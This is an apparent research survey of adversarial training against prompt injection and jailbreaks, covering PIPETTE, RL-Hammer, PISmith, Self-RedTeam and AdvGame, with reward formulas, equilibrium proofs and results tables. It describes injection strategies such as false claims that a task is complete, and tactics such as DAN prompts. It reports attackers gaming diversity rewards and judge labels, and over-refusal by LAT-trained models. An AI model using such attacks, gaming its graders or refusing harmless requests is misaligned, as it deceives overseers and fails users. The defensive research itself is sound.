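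The 40 task pairs were also unusually vulnerable, because He and colleagues chose pairs that static attacks had already broken on the original Qwen3-4B. This makes the rates higher than they would be on ordinary tasks, but it should not favour one collection over the other.

The model trained on RL-Hammer's attacks may owe some of its extra robustness to being less able to complete any task, including an attacker's. On 97 AgentDojo tasks without injections, the original Qwen3-4B completed 60. After reinforcement learning, it completed 59 if it had trained on PISmith's attacks, but only 53 if it had trained on RL-Hammer's.

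The retraining method mattered more than the choice between these two collections. On PISmith's attacks, switching from reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning cut the number of broken pairs on Qwen3-4B from 19 to 5, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks completed from 59 to 52.

Increasing the number of successful attacks by about two-thirds brought no visible benefit on Qwen3-4B. This is surprising enough to need an explanation, but the experiment does not establish that more attacks make a model weaker.

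### Why varied wording is not enough

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to strategy collapse. For example, an attacker that has learned to claim that the user's task is already complete can reuse that claim on task after task, and the defender may learn nothing new from the attacks this adds to the collection.

Both attackers use a training method that encourages this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each task, GRPO samples a group of candidate attacks and compares the reward of each with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

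$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes candidates with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose that one of 32 candidates succeeds and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The successful candidate has an A of about 5.6 and each of the others has −0.18, so training very strongly reinforces the first strategy that works. Once half the candidates succeed, each success has an A of only 1. When all of them succeed, their rewards are the same, so training no longer pushes the attacker to try anything else.

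RL-Hammer and PISmith both have safeguards against repetition, but these operate on wording. Wen and colleagues tested rewards for low word overlap between attacks and for distance between the attacks' embeddings. They found that attackers tend to exploit such rewards, for example by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text at the start. PISmith rewards unpredictable token choices, but it shrinks this bonus once the attacker succeeds often enough, which is when the attacker is most likely to settle on one strategy.

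Measures of wording can miss both shared strategies and differences in strategy. One injection might tell an email agent that its search has finished, and another might tell a banking agent that its balance check has gone through. A similarity score would rate these as varied because their words and subjects differ, yet an agent that learned to distrust such assurances would resist both. Two injections about the same bank transfer might look alike because they share names and account numbers, even if one claims that the task is over and the other is disguised as an item on the user's to-do list. Beutel and colleagues' projection removes some of this subject matter, but what remains still reflects phrasing as well as strategy.

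Other attackers have this problem too. Liu and colleagues measured a similar narrowing when they trained only the attacker, and it can also happen when the attacker and defender train together.

### A dictionary of strategies

PIPETTE tries to measure strategies directly. A small language model reads each successful injection and lists the ways in which it diverts the agent, with an explanation that leaves out names, amounts and other details of the task. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector. PIPETTE then looks for a set of 32 basic strategies from which it can approximately rebuild all the explanations:

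$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\; \tfrac12\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\lambda\|\Gamma\|_{1,1}\qquad\text{with } \|d_k\|_2\le 1$$

The columns of X are the explanation vectors, and the columns d_k of the dictionary D are the basic strategies. Γ holds the amount of each strategy in each explanation. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total size of the amounts, which drives most of them to zero, so each explanation is a mixture of a few strategies. A language model then names and describes each strategy, and PIPETTE merges near duplicates.

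To judge a new attack, PIPETTE finds the mixture of dictionary strategies that best matches it and shows the top five strategies to another language model, the grader. The grader rates how fully these strategies explain the attack on a scale from 1 to 5. The explainability score (ES) is this rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and averaged if the attack uses several strategies.

He and colleagues used the score to test for strategy collapse. Every 25 training steps, they built a new dictionary from all the attacks an attacker had collected so far and measured how well it explained ChatInject attacks, which no attacker had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first 50 steps. PIPETTE's own attacker reached about 0.60.

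This supports the diagnosis, but the score has flaws. A collection that only grows cannot lose a strategy, so any fall in the score must come partly from the scoring method. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies dominate the reconstruction error, which would leave rare ones out of the dictionary. They also have not checked the grader against human judgement. Because both published attackers levelled off, the test better explains why extra successes added little than why PISmith's collection did worse than RL-Hammer's.

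The same score supplies the reward for PIPETTE's attacker:

$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1-\text{ES})$$

Here s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. For a successful attack, this term is 0 if the dictionary explains the attack completely and 1 if it cannot explain it at all. The term is always 0 for a failed attack, so it does not reward the attacker for strange but useless text.

The dictionary has to change during training, or the attacker could find one strategy outside it and repeat that strategy indefinitely. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, adding only strategies that scored below 0.5. It keeps the old strategies too, because the attacker could return to any that were dropped.

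The attacker still gets its ordinary reward for success, which has twice the weight of the novelty reward, and a small reward for correct formatting. PIPETTE standardises each reward separately before adding them up, because adding them first could let the all-or-nothing success reward obscure smaller differences in novelty.

The grader's scale allows high novelty rewards for attacks that are only partly new. If 70% of an attack's components come from known strategies, the attack gets a rating of at most 2, which corresponds to an ES of 0.25 if the ratings map evenly onto the range from 0 to 1. A successful attack rated 2 would earn three quarters of the maximum for novelty. The attacker could therefore earn much of the reward by adding a new element to old strategies. Such attacks may be useful practice for the defender, but they are less novel than the reward might suggest.

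PIPETTE's attacks led to the lowest worst-case ASR in all four setups. The table gives the number of broken task pairs, which totals 15 of 160 for PIPETTE, 33 for RL-Hammer and 43 for PISmith. PIPETTE's advantage is better supported than the difference between PISmith and RL-Hammer because it appears in every setup, although all four setups use the same 40 tasks.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, though, because PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and its attacker trained on 12 task pairs at each step instead of four. Over 250 steps, it trained on each of the 560 pairs more than five times on average, compared with fewer than two for the other attackers. A better test would run PIPETTE's attacker with and without the novelty reward, keeping everything else the same, then train defenders on equal numbers of attacks from each version.

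### Keeping the agent useful

A chat model can refuse a harmful request, but an agent that finds an injection in an email still has to finish the user's task, often with information from the same email. Retraining can damage this ability. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed 15 of the 97 ordinary tasks, down from 39.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the injection but stops halfway through the task gets the same 0 as one that sends money to the attacker. The reward also applies to the whole sequence of actions, so it doesn't indicate where the agent went wrong.

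PIPETTE's retraining method first teaches the agent to make two checks in its written reasoning before it acts. The agent looks for instructions in the latest data it received and verifies that each planned tool call serves the user's task. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for the outcome and for making these checks.

The method also assigns credit to individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly where the injection is. PIPETTE can therefore score each token y_j that the agent has written by asking how likely it would have been with a note that quotes the injection and says to ignore it (z⁺), and with a similar note that says to obey it (z⁻):

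$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^{+},y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H,z^{-},y_{<j})}$$

H is everything the agent has read and done so far, including the injection, and π_θ is now the agent. The agent writes its tokens without either note, as it will have to after release. The score adjusts the training signal for each token:

$$A(y_j)=A_{\text{outcome}}+0.1\cdot\text{clip}\big(r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)-b,\,-2,\,2\big)$$

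A_outcome is the signal for the whole sequence, and b is the average token score in the batch. For example, when b is zero, a token with a probability of 60% under the note to ignore the injection and 20% under the note to obey it has a score of log 3, or 1.1, which raises its signal by 0.11. A token with probabilities of 2% and 40% has a score of −3.0, which clipping limits to −2, so its signal falls by 0.2. Steps that served the user can therefore still get some credit when the sequence ends badly.

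PIPETTE uses two notes because a single note would change the format of the prompt as well as its instructions. The agent might then learn side effects of the note, such as ending its reasoning early. Both notes quote the injection in the same format, so most of these effects should cancel out.

An experiment on Qwen3-4B shows what each part adds. All versions trained on the attacks from PIPETTE's attacker. ASR and the share of user tasks completed under attack are measured on 420 task pairs with ChatInject, and the last column is measured on the 97 ordinary tasks.

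| Training | ASR | User tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Outcome reward only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

Most of the drop in attack success rate comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on the collection. The checks mainly help the agent finish the user's task when an injection is present. The token scores account for the gain on ordinary tasks, but that gain is only four tasks out of 97 and could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that the full method did not measurably harm Qwen3-4B's usefulness than that it improved it.

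### Static and adaptive attacks

On larger models, he and colleagues also compared the complete method with two other defences that change a model's parameters. Meta-SecAlign trains a model to prefer replies that follow the user over ones that follow an injection. SecOPD trains a model to act as a teacher model would if the injection were absent. In the table, static ASR is the average over five attacks on 420 task pairs. The two searches used the 40 vulnerable pairs, and an attack counted as successful if any of its roughly 250 attempts worked.

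| Model and defence | Static ASR | TAP | Genetic search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 13.5% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 17.7% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
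| GPT-OSS-20B, none added | 47.3% | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 2.2% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

The defences perform almost equally against static attacks. On Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD and PIPETTE both let through about one static attack in 200, but the genetic search broke 12 of 40 task pairs under SecOPD and two under PIPETTE. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 2.9 if the samples are treated as independent). On Llama, the search broke five pairs under Meta-SecAlign and one under PIPETTE, which is much weaker evidence of a difference.

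Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD differ from PIPETTE in their training data and methods as well as in how their developers obtained attacks, so PIPETTE's advantage cannot be credited to the dictionary alone. AgentDyn, which supplied the 560 training pairs, also extends AgentDojo. No task appears in both benchmarks, but they share email and banking tools and some of the attackers' aims, such as moving money. On Agent Security Bench, which is less closely related, static attacks succeeded in 0.7% of cases against the PIPETTE-trained Qwen3-4B and 0.5% against Llama.

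On Qwen3.6-27B, the agent completed the user's task in 97.5% of tests under genetic-search attack before PIPETTE training and 90.0% after. But the original agent often completed the injected task as well, so its higher figure does not mean it served users better.

The adaptive attacks were modest. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the injections, using general instructions that did not mention PIPETTE's checks. An attacker with a stronger model, more attempts or instructions aimed at those checks would probably do better. Nasr and colleagues' standard calls for ample computing power and an attack designed around the defence, so PIPETTE has passed only a preliminary test by that standard.

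PIPETTE also runs its attacker only once, against the original model. The novelty reward pushes the attacker from one strategy to the next, but it only finds strategies that work on θ₀. If retraining creates a new weakness, the collection contains no example of it. He and colleagues leave further rounds to future work, noting that a fresh attacker might succeed too rarely against the retrained model to learn anything. If one attempt in 1,000 worked, a training step with 72 candidates would include a success only about 7% of the time. An attacker that trained alongside the defender could start while successes were still common.

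## One model as attacker and defender: Self-RedTeam

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues train a single language model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. At every training step, the model defends against attacks it has just written. Researchers call this kind of training self-play.

### One round of the game

A round begins with a seed, a plain request from the public dataset WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and the other half are harmless but resemble harmful ones in form. In one pair from the paper, the harmful seed is a request for a program that deletes government files, and the harmless seed is a request for one that reads public government files.

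The attacker reasons in a private part of its output and then rewrites the seed prompt. The rewrite should make a harmful seed harder to recognise as harmful, or make a harmless seed look suspicious while keeping it harmless. The defender receives only the finished prompt and also reasons privately before replying. Half of the seeds go to the defender unchanged.

WildGuard, a judge model, then gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses it for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the same rewards with the signs reversed. With both amounts set to 1, the totals are:

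| Prompt | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

Because some seeds are harmless, a defender that refused everything would get the maximum reward on only half of the prompts instead of all of them.

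The attacker gets an additional reward if the judge gives its prompt the same label, harmful or harmless, as the seed. Without this reward, the attacker could turn harmless seeds into harmful requests, and the defender would again get few prompts that it should answer. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, only about 60% of its prompts kept the seed's label. Because the reward depends only on the label, an attacker can also replace one harmful request with an unrelated one without losing the reward. The attacker trained against the fixed defender did this too, writing about disinformation campaigns whatever the seed's subject.

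Both roles also receive a small reward for separating their reasoning from their answer and a penalty for drifting from the original model. Liu and colleagues standardise the rewards of each role separately, which they found critical for one model to learn from opposite signals. The standard version of Self-RedTeam adds ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 harmless prompts, answered by the original model, to preserve the trained model's conversational quality.

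### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about a simplified game. Let π_A be the attacker, π_D the defender, x a prompt and y a reply. The reward r(x, y) is −1 if the reply is unsafe and at least 0 if it is safe, and a refusal always earns exactly 0. The defender tries to raise the average reward and the attacker tries to lower it:

$$V(\pi_A,\pi_D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

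A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, π_A* and π_D*, from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone:

$$V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D)\;\le\;V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\le\;V(\pi_A,\pi_D^*)\qquad\text{for all }\pi_A,\pi_D$$

The theorem states that at any such equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. The proof takes three steps.

1. A defender that refuses everything earns 0 against any attacker. The equilibrium defender does at least as well against π_A*, so the equilibrium value V(π_A*, π_D*) is at least 0.
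2. Suppose that some prompt x₀ gets an unsafe reply from the equilibrium defender. An attacker that sent x₀ every time would push the value down to −1.
3. Since −1 is below the equilibrium value, the attacker would gain by switching to x₀. At an equilibrium neither side can gain by switching, so no such prompt exists.

The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt. Language models choose their replies partly at random, so the proof shows only that the defender's average reward for each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the reward is 0.5 for a safe reply to some question and −1 for an unsafe one, and the defender answers unsafely a quarter of the time. The average is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25, or 0.125, so an attacker with another prompt that averages 0 has no reason to send this one. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains separate attacker and defender models, closes this gap with a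 stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

A defender can also be safe at equilibrium without being useful. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that an equilibrium can include a defender that refuses everything. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no safe reply earns more than 0, the defender gains nothing by answering, and the attacker cannot lower a refusing defender's reward below 0.

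This objection applies to the theorem's simplified reward but not to the rewards in the table above. Under those rewards, an ideal defender that refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one earns +2 each time. By the same three steps, the equilibrium value must be 2, and the attacker would choose any prompt that earned the defender less. Every equilibrium defender therefore behaves like the ideal one, even if its replies are random. So the rewards used in training support a stronger theorem than the published one, provided that the attacker can choose any prompt and the judge's labels are correct.

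### Conditions that training does not meet

The attacker in the proof can switch to sending x₀ every time, but in training it has to rewrite whatever seed it receives, keep the seed's label and stay close to the original model's style. Liu and colleagues treat these extra terms as constraints on the two players and say the theorem then applies unchanged. But their constraints rule out defenders that refuse harmless prompts, and the first step of the proof relies on such a defender. Using the ideal defender instead repairs that step. The second step is harder to repair, because an attacker that must keep producing some harmless prompts cannot send x₀ every time.

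The guarantee also covers only what the judge labels unsafe. If WildGuard doesn't detect a type of harm, replies of that type earn the same reward as safe ones, and an equilibrium defender could give them every time.

Finally, the theorem describes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they stopped training after 200 steps. More than a third of one set of jailbreaks still worked on their largest model after training, so it was still far from the equilibrium of the unrestricted game, where no attack would succeed by WildGuard's labels. Jaques (2025), one of the project's senior researchers, was more cautious than the title of her talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*. She described the game as "at least pointing us in the right direction" towards a provably safe model.

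### Self-play compared with fixed prompts

To test whether self-play helps, Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of prompts, with no attacker. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first three columns show the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful reply, with one reply per prompt. WildJailbreak and HarmBench supply ready-made jailbreaks, and DAN prompts are instructions to act as a character without rules. The fourth column shows the percentage of WildJailbreak's suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the model answered. The last shows the percentage of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's reply to GPT-4o's, adjusted for length.

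| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless prompts answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed prompts, with fine-tuning data | 50.5 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with fine-tuning data | 37.2 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

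With the fine-tuning data, training on fixed prompts cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 74.2% to 50.5%, and self-play cut it to 37.2%. Self-play without that data lowered the rate further but made the model much worse at conversation. Including the data restored its conversational quality.

The advantage of self-play is clearest on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. On DAN prompts, the two methods with fine-tuning data were practically equal on this model, the 3B and 7B Qwen models, and Llama 3.1 8B. On HarmBench, self-play was slightly better on the 3B model and slightly worse on the 7B model and Llama. Part of the benefit therefore seems specific to the kind of rewriting in WildJailbreak.

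It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the attacker adapting to the defender. The fixed prompts appear to have been WildJailbreak's plain requests, without jailbreaks, so the comparison changes both the kind of prompt and whether the prompts change as the defender learns. Training a defender on rewrites from a fixed attacker would separate these two effects.

Qwen2.5-14B was about as robust without hidden reasoning as with it. After self-play without hidden reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. It answered 85.2% with hidden reasoning, and 93.6% with both hidden reasoning and the fine-tuning data.

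Self-play took 44–48% longer than training on fixed prompts, because the model must write the attacks and then learn from 50% more examples. On Llama, it took 2 hours 43 minutes instead of 1 hour 51 minutes on four H200 GPUs. With fine-tuning data included, the two methods took almost the same time on Llama, but self-play was still about 15% slower on Qwen2.5-7B. The extra time is modest, partly because the two roles share one model in memory.

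### Variety of attacks

Jaques argues that once the defender resists an attack, the attacker has to find another, and that this should eventually lead it to cover the whole space of attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested this by sampling about 250 prompts each from the self-play attacker and the one trained against a fixed defender, near the end of training. GPT-4o assigned each prompt to one of 35 published jailbreak tactics. If p_i is the share of prompts that use tactic i, the effective number of tactics is

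$$N_{\text{eff}}=2^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The effective number of tactics equals the actual number when an attacker uses all its tactics equally often, and is lower when a few dominate. When the defender was fixed, the attacker used one tactic, placing the request in a detailed story or setting, in 86.3% of its prompts, and its effective number of tactics was 1.9. Under self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8% of prompts, and the effective number was 4.6.

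Self-play reduced strategy collapse, but 4.6 is still far from 35, and three tactics accounted for 82% of the prompts. A snapshot may understate the variety of attacks the defender faced, since the attacker can change tactics during training. OpenAI later trained GPT-Red against several defenders at once and reports that this made its attacks more diverse.

Other measurements suggest that self-play mostly preserved variety rather than creating it. Attacks from self-play were 17.8% more diverse, measured by sentence-embedding similarity, than those from the attacker with a fixed defender, but only about 4% more diverse than those from the model before any training. They were also much less predictable to the original model than its own attacks, with a perplexity of 24.74 compared with 8.62. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of new strategies, but it could equally reflect odd wording,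 as in one harmless rewrite about which "cryptic prophecy" had contributed to the rise of the Khmer Rouge.

### Over-refusal and the comparison with LAT

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with LAT, which perturbs a model's internal activations during training. On Llama 3.1 8B, LAT gave stronger protection. HarmBench's jailbreaks succeeded 2.3% of the time against the LAT-trained model and 13.8% against the Self-RedTeam model. DAN prompts succeeded 1.0% and 21.3% of the time, respectively. But the LAT-trained model answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the original model answered 92.4% and the Self-RedTeam model 94.8%. On Qwen2.5-7B, LAT lowered the share of harmless prompts answered from 94.8% to 55.2%.

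Self-RedTeam's advantage in usefulness is probably real, but the Llama figure looks like the result of a badly tuned LAT run. Hu and colleagues had tested a LAT-trained Llama 3 8B that answered 44.4% of XSTest. The LAT-trained model in the new comparison answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, so it had not learned to refuse everything. Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that LAT is hard to tune. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, used the same Self-RedTeam settings for Llama and Qwen. That ease of use may matter more to a developer than the extreme XSTest result.

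### Whether the model learned to please its judge

A model trained on WildGuard's verdicts might learn to get favorable verdicts without becoming safer, and WildGuard also scored many of the tests. Liu and colleagues give three replies.

They trained another Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and kept WildGuard for the tests. The model scored better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the one trained with WildGuard. If the gains had come from exploiting WildGuard, changing the training judge should have reduced them.

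They also ran three adaptive attacks and scored them with other judges. PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's fell from 17.0% to 10.5%, according to HarmBench's classifier. GPT-4o scored the third attack, X-Teaming. This is the most persuasive of the three replies because both the attacks and the judges were new to the model.

Their last argument is that four benchmarks, including XSTest and StrongREJECT, have predefined labels, and that Self-RedTeam improved on all of them. But Llama 3.1 8B's score on StrongREJECT fell slightly, from 97.1% to 95.8%. The labels also mark only which prompts are harmful, so a classifier still has to decide whether the model refused. Together, these arguments make it unlikely that the gains are only an artefact of WildGuard, but they would not reveal an error that all of the judges share. A sample of model responses labelled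 by people would help detect such an error.

### Attacks over several turns

X-Teaming spreads a harmful request over several turns of a conversation, so that each question looks innocent. On 50 HarmBench requests, with ten attack plans for each, its success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell only from 76% to 66%. That difference is five requests and could easily be chance (z is about 1.1, treating the samples as independent). The success rate fell from 88% to 80% against the 7B model, and from 88% to 62% against the 3B model.

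A small gain is expected because each round of Self-RedTeam contains only one prompt and one reply. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) extended self-play to whole conversations in *Reflections and Fragments*, a follow-up that shares two researchers with the Self-RedTeam paper. They prove that a defender which sees only a fixed number of recent prompts cannot in general block attacks spread across a conversation and remain helpful. The same question may complete a harmful plan in one conversation and be innocent in another, and the defender may not see the earlier prompts that distinguish the two.

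On WildJailbreak requests, their training lowered the success rate of an untrained multi-turn attacker against a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 15.4% to 7.3%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. The same training had no visible effect on the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually instead of splitting up the request, against Qwen (28% before and 27% after), but lowered it from 73% to 61% against a Gemma model.

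### One set of parameters for opposite aims

Liu and colleagues use one model for both roles to save memory and to have the model find its own weaknesses rather than those that suit an outside attacker. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes a similar design, with a judge that grades each reply from 1 to 5. It presents the conflict between attacking and defending as useful for training the shared parameters.

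In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa and colleagues argue that sharing weakens the attacker. When both roles update the same parameters θ, the combined gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

When the defender wins, r is positive, and the update makes the defender's reply y more likely and the attacker's prompt x less likely. When the attacker wins, r is negative and the update does the opposite. Since both terms change the same parameters, an improvement in one role can undo an improvement in the other. The equilibrium theorem also assumes that each side can change its strategy while the other's stays fixed, which a single set of parameters does not allow.

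The conflict exists but seems small. *Reflections and Fragments* compared the two gradients on the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. On harmful prompts, their average cosine similarity was −0.010, where −1 would mean directly opposed updates and 0 unrelated ones. It was −0.057 when the reward depended only on the final verdict, which is closer to how Self-RedTeam works. Both values are near 0, so the updates cancel little of each other.

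The evidence of interference is clearer in Llama 3.1 8B. Its attacker refused to rewrite 25.3% of seeds, apparently because the model's safety training carried over into the attacking role. The rate was about 0.1% or less in the three Qwen models. The Llama defender still improved, even though about a quarter of its practice attacks were refusals.

La Malfa and colleagues propose freezing the original model and training a small add-on, called an adapter, for each role. On 100 harmful requests to the original 3B Qwen model, the attacker with its own adapter succeeded 35 times and the Self-RedTeam attacker 18 times. At 7B the counts were 24 and 9. The defenders with their own adapters did better than Self-RedTeam's at 3B and about as well at 14B, though Self-RedTeam scored lower in these tests than in its own paper. Sharing parameters appears to weaken the attacker more than the defender, at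 least in larger models.

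## Separate attacker and defender: AdvGame and AdvGRPO

Training one model in both roles seems to weaken the attacker, so two groups have trained a separate model for each role. In AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues at Meta give the attacker and defender rewards that are not exact opposites. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft method that trains the two models with GRPO, which the AdvGame team had found unstable.

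### Rewards that are not opposites

In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, however it fails. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy. Their defender should respond to a harmful request with a deflection, a reply that engages with the subject but steers towards safe information. The judge's instructions give a good deflection 8 to 10 points out of 10, a flat refusal 3 to 5, and both full compliance and unreadable text 0 to 2. If the attacker's reward were the negative of this score, the attacker could gain as much by confusing the defender into writing gibberish as by extracting harmful instructions.

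AdvGame therefore swaps the two scores. When the seed request is harmful, it rewards the defender for deflecting and the attacker for getting the defender to comply. When the seed is harmless, it rewards the defender for complying and the attacker for provoking a deflection. Gibberish gets little reward under either score, so the attacker has to make one kind of request look like the other.

The objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam, the zero-sum method it is aimed at. Under Self-RedTeam's rewards, a meaningless but harmless reply to a harmful prompt would earn the attacker 0, while a harmful answer would earn +2. Paulus and colleagues also object to shared parameters, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks cannot be a safe defender. Their ablations include neither a zero-sum version nor a shared model, so they support both choices by argument rather than experiment.

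### The equilibrium and its assumptions

Let s be the seed and c its label, harmful or harmless. The attacker π_A rewrites s as a prompt x, and the defender π_D sees only x and replies with y. Each side maximises its own reward, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of itself, marked with a 0:

$$\max_{\pi_A}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R_A(c,s,x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_A(x\mid c,s)}{\pi_A^0(x\mid c,s)}\Big]$$

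$$\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R_D(c,s,x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi_D^0(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Paulus and colleagues show that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. For any given prompt, the best distribution of replies depends on the defender's reward and reference copy, and not on how often the attacker sends that prompt. It has a standard closed form:

$$\pi_D^*(y\mid c,s,x)\;\propto\;\pi_D^0(y\mid x)\,e^{R_D(c,s,x,y)/\beta}$$

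The attacker then has a single best response to this defender, and the two strategies together form the equilibrium.

The argument treats each model as a table in which every reply to every prompt has its own adjustable probability, but in a real network, changing one probability changes many others. A more serious problem is that the ideal defender π_D* depends on the seed, which the real defender is never given. For example, a question about how a lock fails could be a rewrite of either a burglar's request or a locksmith's. The ideal defender deflects the burglar's and answers the locksmith's, but the real one receives the same text both times. Its best reply depends on how often the attacker sends that text for each kind of seed, so the two problems can no longer be solved separately and the proof of uniqueness fails. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the ideal defender needs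 the seed.

Unlike Liu and colleagues' theorem, the result does not guarantee safety, even if its assumptions hold. Harmful replies become rare but remain possible, because the drift penalty leaves some probability on every reply that the reference copy might give. With β at 0.1, the value used in training, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of a safe reply over a harmful one by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

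### Learning from comparisons

AdvGame's judge compares two replies and picks the better one instead of giving the models a numerical reward, because Paulus and colleagues consider language models more reliable at comparing replies than at scoring them individually. They link these choices to rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that the judge picks y over y′ is σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ is the logistic function. A reply whose reward is higher by 1 therefore wins 73% of comparisons.

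Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the defender on each winner y_w and loser y_l:

$$\ell_D=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_D(y_w\mid x)\,/\,\pi_D(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_D^0(y_w\mid x)\,/\,\pi_D^0(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

The fraction is the factor by which training has changed the odds of the winning reply over the losing one. It starts at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training multiplies the odds by 22,000, the loss falls to 0.31. The attacker's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of replies. A variant replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one, much like CAPO's, and does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption.

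Each training step works as follows.

1. The attacker writes two prompts for each seed in a batch of harmful and harmless requests.
2. A judge checks whether each prompt keeps the seed's meaning. A prompt that does always beats one that doesn't, and the step skips a seed if both prompts fail.
3. The defender writes two replies to each prompt that passed, and the judge picks the better one.
4. If both prompts passed, the judge compares their winning replies by the attacker's criterion to decide which prompt was the better attack.
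5. Both models update on their winners and losers.

When comparing replies, the judge sees the seed but not the rewritten prompt. Without the check on meaning, an attacker could change a harmless question about cooking into one about gardening, and the defender's helpful answer would look like a deflection. Using the winning replies in step 4 makes the attacker play against a slightly improved defender, which gave slightly better results.

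In steps 1 and 3, each model generates text using a running average of its recent parameters. Under the usual definition of a 0.95 decay rate, the average keeps 95% of its old value at each step and lags roughly 20 steps behind the current parameters. The paper's formula, read literally, gives the new parameters the 95% weight, which would leave almost no lag. DPO can learn from text that the current model did not write, so the lag does no harm in principle.

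### What AdvGame's parts contribute

Paulus and colleagues removed one part at a time from AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of ready-made WildJailbreak jailbreaks that got a harmful reply.

| Version | WildJailbreak ASR |
|---|---|
| Original model | 69.6 |
| Full AdvGame | 8.5 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 16.6 |
| Judge scores replies singly | 30.8 |
| No running average | 49.5 |

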